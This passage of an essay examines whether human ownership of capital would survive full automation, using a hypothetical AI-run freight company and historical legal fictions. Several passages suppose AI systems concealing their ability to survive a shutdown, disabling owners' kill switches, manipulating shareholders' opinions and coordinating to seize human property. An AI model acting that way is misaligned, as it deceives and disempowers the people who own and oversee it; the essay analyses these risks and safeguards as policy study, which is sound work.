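*Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025 by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argued that full automation could make inequality among humans almost unlimited. If machines can do all the work, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs. Trammell and Patel were exploring what would follow if human ownership lasted, and their critics asked why it should last.

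Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied the same week in *Dos Capital*. He listed assumptions he thought the essay left unstated, including that humans would remain the main holders of capital, that they would still invest sensibly when AI systems could outthink them, and that the law would respect private claims however large they grew. He also quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

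Jan Kulveit's *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) gives a more useful version of this objection. Ownership is often a row in a database run by a state or company. That record has practical effect only if the state can detect violations, is willing to act on them and has the force to do so. An economist who assumes secure property therefore also assumes a great deal about government. Kulveit calculates that if an analysis makes ten such assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 per cent.

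That calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably are not. A state strong enough to make Harrow pay its dividends could probably also tax it and stop it from bribing judges. But a state that failed at one of these might fail at all of them.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes how humans could lose their position even if nobody broke the law. European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but industrialists overtook them by investing in new kinds of business. If existing owners capture 99 per cent of the gains in each economic generation and newcomers take the rest, the original owners' share halves after about 69 generations. If existing owners capture half, the original owners' share falls below 1 per cent after seven. Faster growth makes these generations shorter.

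Barnett accepts the comparison but finds it less alarming. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he observes that many aristocrats grew richer while their class lost power, because most industrial wealth was new and did not come at their expense. He calls the equivalent for humans "peaceful disempowerment". A commenter on his essay doubted that even this would happen by default, arguing that industrialists and workers gained a larger share because they could earn money, whereas AI systems would compete with one another until their wages barely covered their running costs. This is a good reply as long as AI systems cannot keep profits, but Harrow's systems already decide how much the company reinvests, so they might not need wages to build up wealth.

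Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, agrees with the sceptics that humanity's stake depends entirely on the survival of present laws. He hopes that AI systems would support humans as American workers support the elderly, through taxes that most people find easier to pay than to escape, but adds that people might rebel or leave if the rate were 99 per cent. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, also point out that every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value. But old people can vote, and most workers expect to grow old. AI systems might not have similar reasons to support humans.

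### Abolition by statute

Mowshowitz thinks AI systems might eventually coordinate to take human property while respecting one another's. Such a seizure would need no statute to ratify it, so the argument that an Act would end human ownership in an orderly way has to come from the older history of legal fictions.

Suppose Harrow had stopped paying dividends twenty years ago, and no court or government could make it start again. The shares would then be a bare title, like the one Marcus kept after selling his slave. A supplier might still doubt a contract because a director had died before signing it, and a shareholder's heirs might still hold up the sale of a depot. A legislature could remove these problems by naming an AI-run body as the owner and confirming its past contracts, as the Fines and Recoveries Act confirmed old recoveries that contained clerical mistakes. The new Act would ratify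 the existing position, because nobody would lose any power or payment they still had.

There is also a practical case for letting such a body own property. Mowshowitz notes that AI systems without property rights would find it very hard to operate and do business. If AI systems already made nearly all the economy's decisions, requiring a human owner for every asset might look as pointless as requiring an imaginary tenant for every landowner.

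This argument fails while Harrow is still paying its shareholders $100 million a year, because the same Act would take all of that money from them. A cautious legislature might instead abolish only their votes, which no longer affect anything, and turn the dividends into a fixed pension of the same amount. That would look like a ratifying statute, but the shareholders would lose their claim to future growth and to whatever was left if the company closed.

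Economic growth could erode this pension as inflation eroded feuduty. If prices stayed the same but the economy doubled in size ten times, a pension of $100 million would still buy as much freight or bread as before, but its share of the economy would fall to about a thousandth of what it had been. Anything in limited supply, such as land, could become much harder for the pensioners to afford.

### Ownership that means less each year

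Shareholders could also lose their rights without any law abolishing shares. Lawyers can keep a word and gradually change its meaning, as Fuller observed of fictions. Judges might decide that Harrow's owners could not overrule its AI systems without expert evidence that the systems were wrong, and the only competent experts might be other AI systems. A later company law might let the systems postpone dividends whenever they judged reinvestment better for the business, so that an "owner" could eventually ask for a payment but not demand one.

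Fagan expects that ownership of autonomous AI could become "increasingly provisional", with the law assigning it to whoever would use the AI efficiently. He also expects the managers of highly automated companies to look more like trustees, whose main job is to protect property. This need not hurt the owners, because the beneficiary of a well-run trust can be rich without making any decisions. Harrow's shareholders could be equally secure, but only if an independent court would remove a disloyal trustee.

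Trammell and Ho's ranking of ways to share the proceeds of AI includes many positions between full ownership and none. Under a basic income, people receive cash and can influence companies only through elections. With a state investment fund, the government also has votes as a shareholder. If people hold their own shares, they can collect dividends and, unless the shares are non-voting, vote without the state's help. A government could move citizens from one of these arrangements to another while still telling them that they owned the economy.

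People might also agree to each change. Kulveit compares humans facing much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with her parents, who can usually change what she wants, often just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence because they are so easily swayed, and Kulveit suggests that adults might need similar protection from AI. But that protection could itself reduce human ownership. If the law treated people as unable to judge an AI system's advice safely, the obvious next step would be to appoint a guardian for their property, and the best-qualified guardian might be an AI system.

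*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes the likely result as the "facade of an old system", in which humans keep nominal ownership but the systems that run the companies hold the practical power. Of the four outcomes, this one requires the least action. No legislature has to vote for it, and shareholders may not notice it while their payments are rising.

### Owners who try to take back control

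Harrow's shareholders might one day vote to close the company and divide its assets. If banks froze its accounts and police shut its data centres, the vote would succeed, and AI control would prove less settled than everyone had thought. If nobody could carry out the decision, that would show that the shareholders' legal title no longer gave them any power. Perhaps neither side would know the result beforehand, just as nobody in 1817 could be sure that a court would still allow trial by battle.

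Such uncertainty makes a contest more likely. Assadi mentions two reasons from bargaining theory why even rational parties fail to reach a deal. Each side may hide its strength, and neither may be able to convince the other that it will keep its promises. Harrow's systems might conceal how easily they could survive a shutdown. The shareholders could promise never to order one, but next year's shareholders could order one anyway.

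Salib and Goldstein think present law makes this worse. They use game theory to argue that humans and AI systems are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The following invented scores show how this works, with the humans' score first:

| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
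| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI systems keep the peace, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI systems attack, humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. The AI systems face the same choice, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1.

Rights to own property and make contracts would let the two sides trade, which would make peace more valuable. Suppose peace was now worth 5 to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent would still bring only 4, so neither side would want to start a war if it trusted the other. But peace would not be guaranteed, because a side that expected an attack would still get more by fighting, 1 instead of 0.

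A critic in the comments on "Consider granting AIs freedom" objected that a bargain that avoids a war may still be extortion. Harrow's systems might offer the shareholders $50 million a year to give up their votes without a fight. If the shareholders' ability to cause trouble kept falling, the next offer might be $5 million. Abraham Thornton's right to battle and the Scottish superiors' right to refuse permission were also worth only as much as the trouble they could cause.

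Trammell and Ho discuss one way to preserve that ability. The government could give citizens shares together with "kill switches", which let each owner shut down or destroy particular machines. A person whose labour was worthless could then withdraw capital as workers now withdraw labour in a strike. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that building ways to destroy essential equipment would be very dangerous. The switches would at least keep human ownership from becoming purely formal. But an AI system would have a strong reason to disable them before anyone used them, so the switches would have to be in place while humans could still protect them.

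Owners could also start a contest by asking for too much. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* warns that if they used their legal rights to take everything AI systems earned, the systems would have a clear reason to join forces against them. The shareholders' safest course might be to collect their $100 million and not vote, but this would make their votes easier to take away.

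### How far the comparison with 1833 and 1852 holds

The Fines and Recoveries Act did not affect landowners' incomes, and the Common Law Procedure Act removed the fictitious John Doe but still let Anne Carter claim her farm. Abolishing Harrow's shares, by contrast, would take $100 million a year from a thousand people and give it to whoever controlled the company.

The people who used the old lawsuits also had little reason to keep them. A father and son who agreed to sell their land could get the same result from a deed for less money. Carter and William Budd disagreed about who owned the farm, but neither gained anything from the imaginary lease. Harrow's shareholders, by contrast, receive their money because they hold the shares. In this respect they are more like the court officers, whom Parliament had to compensate, than the landowners who paid the fees.

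The legislature would also be in a different position from the Parliament of 1833. Many members of that Parliament owned land and stood to gain from cheaper sales, but its authority did not depend on common recoveries, and its courts could enforce the new deeds. A legislature considering AI ownership might get most of its revenue, advice and even means of enforcement from AI-run organisations. Kulveit and colleagues describe how economic power could influence policy, and the new policy could then add to that power.

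This makes it hard to say who would pass a ratifying Act. If a human legislature could still force Harrow to obey it, humans could reverse the AI systems' decisions by passing a law, so control would not be settled. If the legislature could not, its Act would record a decision that others had in effect already made. In an intermediate case, the state could seize Harrow's bank accounts but no human could run its business. The shareholders' income would then be fairly safe, but the legislature would have no obvious reason to take it away.

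### Consent and compensation

If 98 per cent of Harrow's shareholders voted to give up their shares, whether they had really consented would depend on who had advised them, what information they had and what would have happened if they had refused. Even so large a majority would be weak evidence of consent if an AI system had written the proposal, answered the shareholders' questions and spent years shaping their opinions.

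The law could require independent advisers to question Harrow's shareholders without its AI systems present, as the 1833 Act required wives to be questioned without their husbands. But the wives still had to go home to their husbands afterwards, and the shareholders would still have to live in an economy that the AI systems ran. The shareholders might also have no human adviser who understood the company.

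Compensation raises a similar difficulty. At the stock price of £50 used earlier, the Scottish formula for feuduty would give the shareholders twenty years' income, or $2 billion. They could be better off with that money than with shares in a risky freight company, but only if they could spend it and courts protected it. A legal system that could make Harrow's new owners pay $2 billion, and then protect the money from them, could probably have made them keep paying dividends.

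Compensation would matter most where human title still had some force. The shareholders might sensibly accept it while the government was strong, especially if they could invest the money in assets they controlled directly. If they waited until nobody could enforce their rights, the payment would be a gift that the AI systems could take back. The British Parliament gave up its power over Australia without payment and lost almost nothing, but Britain did not depend on income from that power.

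### Would it help to ban AI ownership in advance?

Several American states already deny AI systems legal personhood, and a legislature could go further and forbid them to own anything. Such a law would stop Harrow's systems from registering the shares in their own name but, like the personhood laws, would not limit what the directors could delegate. By design, the A-corp proposal requires a human owner for a company that AI systems run.

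A ban might also lead to new pretences, as the statute of 1285 led to the common recovery. If every company needed a human owner, AI systems might pay someone $50,000 a year to hold the shares and sign whatever they sent him. The register would correctly list him as the owner, but he would have agreed not to use an owner's powers. Courts could treat these arrangements as void only if they discovered them.

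The ban would still have some value. Under it, courts could order a human or a human institution to act, and shareholders would keep their claim to dividends. Ending human title would require an open repeal, which would give opponents time to organise. These advantages depend on humans controlling the courts, so the ban is most useful before AI control is settled.

Laws about control would have to address how companies operate. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* recommends requiring human involvement, or at least systems that humans can audit and control, and preventing independent populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own costs. A rule might require Harrow to keep a second team that could run the depots without the AI systems, and to have that team do so once a year as a test. This would be expensive, and competitors in countries without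 the rule could charge less, so such rules would probably need international agreement.

Assadi would object that a permanent ban on AI property could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent, because it would give every AI system the same grievance against humans. If he is right, a legislature would have to choose between reserving property for humans and giving AI systems a reason to respect property rights. Limited rights might be a compromise, but even a small share of profits could compound into a large fortune, so the limits would matter more than what the right was called.

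### The conditions for abolition

The history suggested five conditions that affect whether a legal form ends. The cost of keeping human title seems a weaker reason for abolition than its size suggests. It is $100 million a year, far more than any landowner paid for a recovery, but most of that is the shareholders' income. The waste that a reformer could remove without hurting the shareholders would be small, perhaps the cost of meetings, signatures and the occasional delay.

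Danger would matter more. If Harrow delivered most of a country's food, a shareholder vote to shut it down could frighten humans as well as AI systems. One alarming use of an old right was enough to end trial by battle, and the legislature might respond the same way to a reckless group of shareholders. It could instead remove the danger without ending ownership, by restricting the right to shut down essential companies and leaving dividends alone.

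A replacement would be harder to design than it was in 1833. The shareholders would need another source of income, and the shares would need a new owner. AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so "the AI that runs Harrow" might not identify anyone in particular. A legislature could give the property to a company with no members, but it would still have to decide who could speak for that company if two groups of AI systems both claimed to run it.

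Harrow's thousand shareholders would lose under the law, and so would everyone with a pension if it covered all human shareholdings. Their opposition would normally be a powerful obstacle. But Trammell and Patel report that in 2022, 42 per cent of Americans held no stocks, and that the rest owned them very unequally. Once wages had disappeared, voters without shares might support a law that took Harrow's profits and divided them among all citizens. Mowshowitz expects heavy redistribution of this kind if democracy survives extreme inequality. A dispute among humans could therefore end human ownership as it now exists, through an Act that openly changed who benefited.

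The legislature's reasons depend on who it answers to. If it answered to human voters, it might tax Harrow or share out its profits, but would have little reason to give the company to its AI systems while the dividends were worth having. If it answered to the AI systems, it might still leave the shares alone, because an empty title that bothers nobody can last for centuries. A ratifying statute would be most likely after the payments had stopped and the paperwork had become a nuisance. By then, the shareholders would already have lost everything the shares once gave them.
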